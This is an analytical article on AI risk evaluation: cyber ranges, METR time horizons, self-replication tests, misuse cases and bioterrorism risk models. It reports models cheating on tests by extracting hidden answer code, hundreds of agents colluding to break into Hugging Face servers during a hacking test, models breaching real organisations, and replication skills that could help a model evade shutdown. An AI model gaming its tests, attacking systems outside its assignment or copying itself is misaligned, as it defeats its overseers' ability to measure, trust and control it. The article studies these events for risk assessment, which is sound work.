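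Another reason to doubt that defenders will come out ahead soon is that attackers often don't need unknown flaws. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive emails and the misuse of valid accounts. Some equipment in sectors such as energy was designed long before anyone thought of connecting it to the internet, and its owners may be unable to update it. A model that is better at finding flaws does little to help an organisation that has not dealt with the weaknesses it already knows about. Over several years, though, defenders could gain the advantage if developers use these models to check most new software before release.

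The cyber ranges can't show whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, because AISI measured how AI helps attackers without giving defenders any AI beyond standard automated protection. AISI plans to add active defences. Tests with a model on each side would provide more evidence about the balance between attack and defence than another successful attack on a network without active defences.

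### What frequent attacks can check

Cyber forecasts are much easier to check than biological ones because cyberattacks happen all the time. The 2025 biology study's two median estimates of the yearly epidemic risk, 0.3% and 1.5%, imply a 97% and an 86% chance of ten years without a large epidemic. The likelihood ratio is only 1.13, so ten years without one would barely help show which estimate was better.

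By contrast, the NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in a year. If such incidents occurred independently at a steady rate, the yearly count would typically vary by about 9 in either direction (the square root of 80), so a doubling to 160 would stand out within a year. Real counts are less regular, because one flaw can lead to many attacks at once and agencies sometimes change how they count. Even so, someone who forecasts a doubling of serious attacks can find out fairly soon if they were wrong.

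Data on ordinary attacks are much less useful for checking estimates of catastrophic risk. A cyberattack that killed thousands of people would be as unprecedented as a large engineered epidemic, and a thousand ordinary ransomware cases are little help in estimating its probability. Researchers have to model such an event, for example as a computer worm that spreads by itself. AI could triple the number of ordinary attacks without making the worst ones three times as likely, if the worst ones depend on rare motives or on access to industrial equipment. The number of ordinary attacks could also stay flat while a state prepared a much larger one.

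The range results can be checked against attacks on ordinary companies once open-weight models match the Astra models' hacking ability, which Haigh expects during 2027. From then on, attackers will not have to get past a developer's safeguards. If the range results are a good guide to harm, break-ins at small and poorly defended organisations should rise noticeably within about a year. If break-ins don't rise, either defenders will have improved faster than they have in the past, or something the ranges leave out, such as the risk of being noticed, will have mattered more than technical skill.

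## What does growing autonomy add to the risk?

Autonomy, the ability to carry out a long task without human help, can add to two different risks. It can let a malicious person do more with less skill and labour, and it can let a model cause harm that nobody asked for. The cyber ranges are relevant to the first risk, because models there carried out whole attacks by themselves after a tester told them to attack. An example of the second is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) broke into Hugging Face's servers during an OpenAI test, although nobody had told them to.

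### Misuse and unrequested harm

Autonomy increases the risk of misuse at two links in the chain from the first section, because more people can attempt an attack and each attempt is more likely to succeed. An attack that used to take a skilled team a month might take one person a weekend. In the worked example, the yearly risk of harm without AI was 0.2%. If autonomous models doubled the number of serious attempts and tripled the chance of successful execution, that risk would rise sixfold, to 1.2%.

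Growing autonomy should add the most risk in hacking, where a model can do every step itself. In biology, a model can take over only the work that people do on a computer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives plasmid design as an example. Plasmids are the rings of DNA that the novices in the laboratory trial had to assemble. Models that can search databases and run design software might cut the design work from weeks to days, although they still struggled to complete a design alone.

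Unrequested harm doesn't need a malicious person. Misuse estimates start from the number of people who seriously attempt an attack, so they leave out a model that breaks into a company while its user only wants a program fixed. That hazard needs a separate calculation, roughly

P(unrequested catastrophe in a year) ≈ R × u × c × s

Here R is the number of times a year that people set an agent to work, u is the probability that an agent does something seriously unauthorised, c is the probability that nobody stops it in time, and s is the probability that the consequences grow into a catastrophe. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 million runs a year, u is 1 in 100,000, c is 10% and s is 1 in 100,000. The result is 0.1% a year, which is half the figure for misuse without AI.

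R grows with ordinary commercial use, so this risk can rise even if the number of criminals stays the same. The formula also does not account for the faults that copies of one model share, which may cause many of them to go wrong at the same time.

Developers usually guard against misuse by training a model to refuse harmful requests or by selling it only to vetted customers, but neither measure stops the model from exceeding its instructions on a harmless request. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists "malicious misuse by human actors" separately from "unauthorized, misaligned model behavior". The two hazards can still overlap, for example if a criminal starts an autonomous attack and then loses control of it.

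### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of autonomy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, using a success rate of 50%. AISI borrowed the method for its hacking puzzles but mainly uses a success rate of 80%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. One way to write it is

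P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

where t is the time a human expert needs, H is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the model succeeds half the time. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks.

The table gives some of METR's results. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the figures for the two Opus models in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Faisal (2026) reports the figure for GPT-6 Astra in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information.

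| Model | When METR published a result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | about 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
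| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

METR changed its tasks twice over this period, so the rows are not strictly comparable. After the first change, to a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models, and the new values generally stayed within the old margins of error.

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the latest update. Over a year, the older rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 and the newer one by about 10.

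A 12-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long people take to do them. It doesn't mean that a model can run unattended for 12 hours, and agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The human times are for someone new to the project, so an experienced employee would need less time.

A 50% horizon is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. An attacker could find out which tasks a model does reliably and use it only for those, so the average may understate how useful the model is for misuse.

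Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks become hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but become steadily harder after that. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means a steady doubling time can hide large differences in how much a model has improved.

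METR's tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check, unlike most real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. He finds that the 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on the chart predicted.

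METR has started to test this gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, including some from more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

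Weak judgement in a model should limit the model acting alone more than it limits a malicious user, who can choose the target and discard the model's bad ideas. But weak judgement gives little protection against accidents, because an agent that misjudges what it is allowed to do can cause damage without a good plan.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the effect of cheating

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got three very different horizons, depending on how it scored these attempts:

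| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest of the three figures is nearly seven full-time work weeks, as Transformer points out in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work because excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and it considers its tasks unreliable above 16 hours.

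How to score the cheating depends on what the result is used for. An employer who wants honest work should count it as failure. Someone who wants to know what the model could do within the rules might exclude it, since the model might have succeeded without cheating. For assessing the risk of harm that nobody requested, a successful cheat is direct evidence of a worrying ability, because the model found a weakness in its test environment and exploited it against the tester's wishes.

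The results still rule out a horizon of two hours, but hardly anyone would have suggested a horizon that short for a frontier model in June 2026. A reassuring conclusion needed a trustworthy upper limit, which the test could not provide. A model with a horizon of 15 hours and one with a horizon of 35 hours could both have produced these results, so the test should do little to change how likely anyone thinks one horizon is compared with the other.

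METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That is reasonable, but the conclusion then depends mostly on what METR believed before its own test. Seven months earlier, METR had estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes, precise enough to support its judgement that the model was a low-risk step.

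METR also found the cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected misbehaviour inside the company and reported it. METR thought that OpenAI would therefore probably detect worse tendencies too, but warned that a later model that misbehaved less visibly might only have learned to hide it. METR published this on 26 June. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In that incident at least, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI understood what had happened, which weakens METR's argument.

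### Self-replication

A model that could copy itself to other computers would be much harder to switch off. AISI tests the skills this would require with RepliBench, a set of tasks that cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, starting a copy there, and keeping it running. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

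AISI judged that models were still unlikely to replicate in real conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would have to complete every stage in sequence, undetected. If a model had an independent 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). With the same average but uneven chances, 85% at two stages and 35% at the other two, it would succeed about 9% of the time. The models AISI tested were uneven in this way. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at starting copies and keeping them running.

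The rise from 5% to 60% is therefore good evidence that the skills are improving, but it does not mean that a model has a 60% chance of escaping. The 9% chance of completing the whole sequence offers little reassurance, because the two weakest stages have the most room to improve. Raising both from 35% to 85% would increase that chance to 52%. The results are also more than a year old.

AISI found no evidence in 2025 that models tried to replicate without instructions. It also had not caught any model sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) without being told to. RepliBench measures whether a model can replicate when told to, so it does not provide an estimate of u, the probability that an agent does something seriously unauthorised.

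### What agents did without instructions in 2026

The events of 2026 provide some evidence about u. METR investigated the Hugging Face intrusion and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They were taking a hacking test at the time, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

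GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating had already shown that a model may attack the test instead of doing the task. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) treats the intrusion as a prominent example of the same tendency to put a high score ahead of what the designers want. The intrusion also showed that this tendency could affect an outside company and that hundreds of agents could join in. A time-horizon run, with one agent on one task, could not have revealed the cooperation. But the 700 agents were communicating with one another, so the incident is statistically closer to a single event than to 700 separate pieces of evidence.

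Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Code from one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic attributed the breaches to misconfigured tests. Unlike results from the cyber ranges, the breaches show that models can get into at least some real organisations. They don't show how often models would succeed or whether those organisations were well defended.

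AISI has since run tests to measure such behaviour. In one set of 122 runs, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions. If each happened in a different run, about 16% of runs included one, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 23%. In another test, which was entirely simulated, an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

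The newer model completed unrequested attacks at 4.6 times the older model's rate, but it may not have been 4.6 times as inclined to overstep. AISI counted completed attacks, and GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking. If both models had started unrequested attacks equally often, the weaker one would have failed more often and scored lower. Counting attempts too would help separate inclination from skill. Whichever explains the difference, a higher rate of completed attacks is a reason to expect more harm.

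### How much did faulty tests explain?

Misconfiguration probably explains much of the Anthropic case. If testers tell a model to attack practice targets and accidentally leave real ones within reach, the model may have no good way to tell them apart. Nobody asked for the harm, but the model may have done roughly what its instructions implied. The case would then be weak evidence that the model ignores limits it understands.

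A faulty test explains less about the Hugging Face intrusion. Poor isolation gave the agents the opportunity, but the intrusion was not part of their assignment, and most of them joined in. However, OpenAI had set them to work on hacking, which gave them far more reason to attempt a break-in than an agent organising someone's invoices would have.

AISI's simulated test is the hardest to dismiss as an accident, because the testers controlled the whole environment and had defined which targets were out of bounds. But AISI ran GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's classifiers for hacking, which might have blocked some of the attacks. The model may also have recognised the simulation and behaved differently than it would on a live network. Thezvi notes that OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, so this doubt is likely to grow.

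A test's result is still relevant to risk even if the test was misconfigured, because ordinary companies will also give agents more access than they intended, and most have less experience with agents than Anthropic or OpenAI. The incidents should raise long-run estimates only a little if developers can easily prevent such mistakes, but they are a fair sample of what to expect if the mistakes are a normal part of using agents.

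None of these rates can directly replace the invented value of u, because the testers chose hacking tasks and, in AISI's simulation, gave the model something out of bounds to attack. Multiplying 29.2% by 100 million ordinary runs would give 29 million unrequested attacks a year, which is absurdly high. But the tests can show whether one model oversteps more often than another in the same situation.

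### Did anyone change an estimate?

No forecaster appears to have published matching probabilities of catastrophe from before and after the July incidents. Existing forecasting records are mostly about capability. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. By March, she thought her forecasts for software work were much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week is at about the top of her January range, though METR measured it on a different set of tasks.

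Several prominent people became more alarmed in November because four METR researchers, after 11 weeks at Anthropic, concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If capabilities improve faster, developers have less time to learn how to control each model before the next one arrives.

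After the report, Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone or something overthrowing the government. Mother Jones also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who now expects very rapid self-improvement in 2027. The magazine calls such short timelines for disaster an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks. Because "reasonable chance" is not a number and there is no earlier figure to compare it with, nobody can calculate how much Christiano's estimate changed.

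The evidence behind the alarm is also hard to check because Anthropic redacted the most important data. OpenAI found only a small acceleration at its own company on a similar measure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the changes but thinks people should have made many of them months earlier, because the developers had already been describing the same acceleration. Under the balancing rule from the first section, someone who fully expected METR's finding had no reason to change their estimate when it came.

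The July incidents should have changed estimates of u more than estimates of s, the probability that an unauthorised action grows into a catastrophe. In the invented figures used earlier, misuse contributes 0.2% a year and unrequested harm 0.1%, so tripling u would raise the total from 0.3% to 0.5%. But for someone who thinks s is a thousand times smaller, the total would stay at almost exactly 0.2%, even if they accepted everything that METR, Anthropic and AISI reported.

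## What do tests of intelligence and weapons work show?

Governments pay people to do intelligence and weapons work and would like AI to do it better, whereas almost everyone agrees that an epidemic would be a disaster, whoever caused it. In September 2026, Anthropic's red team published tests of two kinds of intelligence and weapons work, locating people from small pieces of information and writing flight software for small, simulated attack drones.

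### Finding people

Anthropic argues that the cost of analysis protects people from intelligence agencies more than secrecy does. Identifying information is often free online or cheap to buy, but analysts who can search and connect it are expensive. If a model can do the analysts' work, a small group could do what only an agency could do before, and an agency could analyze data it holds but has never had time to read.

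In one test, models had to work out which accounts on different platforms belonged to the same person. The 200 tasks used posts that a model had written for two fictional protest movements. Anthropic scored the answers with a standard measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the model's claimed matches that are correct, and R is the share of the true matches that it finds. Claude Mythos Preview did best. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 was about as good on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind when the fictional people hid more carefully. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a typical sample, which would take a person about two and a half hours just to read.

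The speed is impressive, but the accuracy may not carry over to real data, because the posts were repetitive and artificial and real searches can involve far more accounts. Suppose a model recognises a true match 90% of the time and wrongly matches 1% of unrelated accounts. If only one candidate is the right one, about 91% of the model's matches would be correct in a search of ten candidates, but only about 8% in a search of a thousand.

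In another test, models had to locate 6,000 social media photographs without searching online. Anthropic had no human results for these photographs, so it compared the models with players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess locations from street images. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 km, compared with 37 km for Mythos Preview. The players could look around each scene, which should have helped them, but they were not intelligence analysts, who would also use other tools. The result makes it plausible that the best models beat the best people at this task, but it doesn't establish this because the models and players saw different images.

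Location estimates with a median error of 37 km are of little use to someone looking for an address. Mythos Preview placed 23.7% of the photographs within 1 km of their true locations, but this helps only users who can tell which placements are accurate.

Anthropic also tested whether models could locate the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of their posts in 2010. The best models had a median error of about 20 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. Between them, six models placed 135 users within 1 km of their homes. Anthropic attributed 23 of those to luck, which leaves 112, or 6.6% of the users. Most of the 112 had named a specific place, but 17 had revealed their location only through how they talked and local references. To check whether the models had memorized this public dataset, Anthropic gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 users, and no model could locate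 them.

| Model | Median error, photographs | Median error, posts | Simulated drone strikes that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 20 km | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 21 km | 10% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 22 km | 20% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31 km | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 26 km | 1.6% |

### Drone software

The last column of the table comes from a test in which models wrote code to guide a simulated drone to a vehicle. A model had 12 flights in each trial and could revise its code between flights. Anthropic ran five trials in each of nine settings. Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80% of flights, but no model could reliably hit one that was camouflaged, took evasive action or was surrounded by decoys.

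These percentages are less precise than they would be if the 540 flights per model were independent. The flights in a trial use versions of the same program, so they tend to succeed or fail together. In the easiest setting, Mythos Preview scored 70% and Mythos 5 scored 53%, but each score comes from only five separate attempts to write a program, so the gap could easily be due to luck.

The two other drone tests had similar results. Most models could drop a simulated load accurately on a stationary target, but when the target was moving and the wind was gusty, Opus 5 succeeded 28% of the time and no other model succeeded more than 7% of the time. In the navigation test, all models except Sonnet 5 could fly a route with a clean satellite signal, but none succeeded in the hardest setting, where the signal was misleading.

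The results Anthropic published show large differences between models more clearly than a trend over time, although Anthropic presents the tests as evidence of steady progress. The models compared were all available in 2026, and the newer Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview on all three measures in the table. No human engineer attempted the drone tasks, so the tests don't show how the models compare with the scarce experts whose work they might replace.

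Anthropic calls the results "a floor rather than a ceiling", because the models had no internet access, no ready-made solutions and no human partner. This seems right for their ability to write the software, but less clearly right for a working weapon, since the simulation left out much of what can go wrong with real equipment. Anthropic acknowledges that materials and manufacturing remain obstacles and that it didn't measure uplift.

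### What users were already doing

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes what some users did with Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of its cases concern conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The Yemeni group used Claude in place of software engineers to work on a guided rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic found no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that could run without Claude.

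In Russia, an apparent team of freelancers worked on a swarm of drones that could choose targets, including people, without human approval. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. One Chinese user drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a torpedo defence. Another built software for planning attacks on air defences, and partway through changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The other two cases involved buying restricted goods for Russian customers and gathering public information about a foreign microwave weapon.

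The surveillance cases show more clearly how AI can replace labour. A single consultant working for Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. In a Chinese unit that monitors religious groups, a single office with an AI assistant produced thousands of investigations a month, work that had once required many teams of analysts. An operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria.

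These cases are good evidence that people want to use models for this work, but weaker evidence of how much the models helped. The users in the weapons-building cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, and some might have finished the same software later without Claude. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, so these cases do not show how common such misuse is.

None of the weapons or surveillance cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Mythos class. A government or armed group may get most of what it wants from a weaker model, including an open-weight one that nobody can switch off. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion and argues for caution about open weights and for limits on China's access to advanced chips. Both policies would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, which is a reason for outside researchers to repeat the tests.

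### Small groups and states

A model mainly gives a small group skills it didn't have, while a state, which already employs people with those skills, can mainly do more of the same work. The uplift ratio from the first section, which divides the success rate with a model by the rate without one, measures the gain in skill but can miss the gain in the amount of work done. If an agency's analysts already identify the right person 90% of the time, the ratio can't exceed 1.11, however good the model is.

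Even a model no more accurate than the analysts could let the agency assess many more cases. If reading one file takes two and a half hours, 100 analysts working eight-hour days can read 320 files a day. A hundred copies of a model that takes 11 minutes per file and runs day and night could assess about 13,000, or 41 times as many. For people the agency previously had no time to investigate, this increase could matter much more than better accuracy.

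Some of the misuse cases do not fit this distinction neatly. The group in Yemen needed software engineers, as a small group might, but it was also working on a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km. Private contractors can also sell a state skills it lacks. The distinction still affects what a developer can do, because blocking accounts may stop an amateur, but a state can buy access through intermediaries, run an open-weight model or eventually train its own.

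### Testing by governments

Governments can test for things that companies cannot, because they know what is secret. In the United States, much of this work falls to CAISI, the government centre that helped test Kimi K3's hacking ability. In May 2026, its parent agency, NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

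NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from across the government take part, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. The announcement includes no scores.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed several agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that a model which meets a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to the model for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert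 can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the process, while the agencies keep the final decision. No comparable public process appears to exist for intelligence or weapons work.

Less information about the government's tests has come out since then. At the end of June, US senator Ted Budd cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that in September the White House still had not released the voluntary testing framework it had completed in August.

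By November, CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent leader. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* says the center had stopped publishing its research and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute its findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and influence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

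Some work is still published through partners. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI. The questions test knowledge that could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 models averaged roughly 50% and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The scores measure accuracy, so they do not show how much the models would help a novice.

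Even less is public about nuclear weapons. In 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US warheads, and the two later developed a classifier to detect worrying nuclear questions. They do not appear to have published a score for what models know about nuclear weapons. A high score might not change estimates of the risk from small groups much, because nuclear material is so hard to obtain.

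### What secrecy hides

Outsiders can't see the classified tasks, the pass marks or the scores, so they can't work out a likelihood ratio for the results. An agency has good reasons to hide its questions, because they could point an attacker towards useful knowledge and developers could train their models on them. But it can still publish overall scores without the questions, as Scale AI did for DualChem.

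An agency's silence about a model is a bad sign only if the agency is more likely to publish reassuring results than alarming ones. Suppose it publishes 60% of reassuring results and 10% of alarming ones. Silence is then 2.25 times as likely after an alarming result (0.9 / 0.4), so a reader who saw a 20% chance that the model was dangerous should raise it to 36%. If the agency publishes nothing regardless of what it finds, the ratio is 1 and silence is no evidence either way. The halt that the Associated Press describes is closer to the second case. CAISI did publish its results for Kimi K3, which came out after Budd's letter, but one Chinese model is not enough to show how CAISI chooses what to publish.

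### Why these results are so hard to turn into a risk

The chain in the first section counts attempts at a catastrophe and how many of them succeed. This works reasonably well for a small group with an armed drone, although one drone is unlikely to kill thousands of people. The method fails for a state that conducts surveillance every day or improves a missile over ten years, because that activity can't be divided into separate attempts.

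People also disagree about which outcomes are harmful. A more accurate weapon might kill fewer bystanders, or it might make a government more willing to use force. Better intelligence could expose a dissident or prevent an attack. If two rival states both make such improvements, perhaps neither gains an advantage, or perhaps each becomes more afraid that the other will strike first.

The largest risk may therefore come from a link that these tests don't measure at all, the effect on war between major powers. Suppose the chance of such a war is 1% a year, and better AI targeting could change it to anywhere between 0.8% and 1.3%. The possible increase of 0.3 percentage points is larger than the whole 0.2% yearly risk in the worked example, but the effect could also be a reduction. A drone's hit rate in a simulator gives almost no information about which is more likely. (All these figures are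 invented.)

In most fields, a government could help by publishing an independent baseline, but in intelligence and weapons work it also wants the capabilities being tested. Scientific American describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the company's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's chief technology officer is also on the president's new Super Intelligence Force. An official who reads that a model can find people faster than any analyst may consider it dangerous if a rival has it, but want to buy it if a rival does not.

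## How is a capability finding turned into a probability of harm?

Researchers have built risk models for engineered epidemics and computer worms because these harms divide neatly into separate attempts, unlike surveillance and missile development. A risk model is a calculation that breaks a harm into steps, estimates each and combines the estimates. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has published one for each harm to estimate how much the risk would rise if a future test found that AI had given many more people a skill that few now have.

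### From attempts to expected harm

The chain in the first section started from the number of serious attempts a year. Risk models often split that number in two, and they add the damage at the end:

expected harm per year = A × R × S × D

Here A is the number of people with the means to try, R is the share of them who try in a given year, S is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage when one does. If access to a model changes R₀ and S₀ to R₁ and S₁, the marginal risk is

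A × D × (R₁ × S₁ − R₀ × S₀)

Most capability tests provide evidence only about S₁, so two people can agree completely about a test's result and still disagree about the expected harm. Suppose a trial shows that a model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1% to 5%. Suppose also that a million people have the means to try and that a success would kill a million. Someone who thinks one in a million of those people tries each year should conclude that the model adds 40,000 expected deaths a year, while someone who thinks one in 100 million tries should conclude that it adds 400.

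### A lone attacker and an epidemic

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applies a formula of this kind to one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, not directed by a state or a terrorist organisation, makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti splits the chance of success into three factors (L, O and E), so the formula has six factors in all.

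| Factor | Evidence available | Test that could inform it |
|---|---|---|
| A: people with the training and money | Good (data on degrees and incomes) | None |
| L: share who could make the virus in a laboratory | Weak, and experts disagree | Laboratory trials |
| O: share of those who could also get materials and escape detection | Indirect | Trials of attack planning |
| R: share who would try in a given year | Weak, though security agencies may know more | None |
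| E: chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Very little in public | Expert exercises in virus design |
| D: deaths per epidemic | Good for natural epidemics | None |

L depends partly on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that about 32% of people who put in one month of effort would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. The estimates draw on past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, with data on diets and gym memberships as a rough check. A model that helps only the most persistent people would therefore raise overall success very little.

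The scenario then assumes two test results. In a laboratory trial, frontier models raise the share of science graduates who make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In a planning trial, models help graduates write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. No published trial has reported either result, and the Active Site trial found no such gain on easier laboratory tasks.

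Righetti estimates most of the factors separately for three groups. Where the second table shows two values, the first is today's estimate and the second assumes both test results.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| O | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

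(Righetti's own table labels O as the share who would be caught, but the values match the success rates in the rest of the report.)

Multiplying down each column gives the expected number of successful releases a year without further AI progress. That is about 0.0060 for the PhDs, 0.0016 for the graduates and 0.0005 for everyone else, or 0.0081 in total. Righetti puts E at 20%, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is

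0.0081 × 20% ≈ 0.16%

The same calculation with the second set of values gives 1.1%. Righetti's published figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, differ slightly from these results because they come from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer many thousands of times draws a random value from each factor's plausible range and multiplies the values together.

The laboratory trial would directly measure only one of the numbers that change, the graduates' rise from 1% to 11%. Changing that number alone raises the yearly chance from 0.16% to 0.47%, about threefold. The rest of the sevenfold rise depends on Righetti's assumptions that a model this helpful to graduates would also help the other groups in the laboratory, and that more people would try if they knew their chances had improved.

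The planning trial, by contrast, has no separate effect on the total. Righetti expects better plans to raise O, but expects the extra people who reach that stage to be less able on average, and assumes the two effects cancel.

PhDs make up less than 0.1% of the people in the table but account for about 74% of the baseline risk. In the AI scenario, graduates account for 60% of the risk. An error in the assumed willingness of a small number of trained biologists would therefore badly distort the baseline estimate, while the estimate for the AI scenario depends more on how many graduates would try.

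### Deaths per epidemic, and the reviewers

Dividing expected deaths by the chance of an epidemic gives the deaths that each estimate implies per epidemic. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a summary page for the report, gives different figures from the full text. It has the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths. If those deaths correspond to the increase of half a percentage point, the implied toll is

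10,000 / 0.005 = 2 million deaths per epidemic

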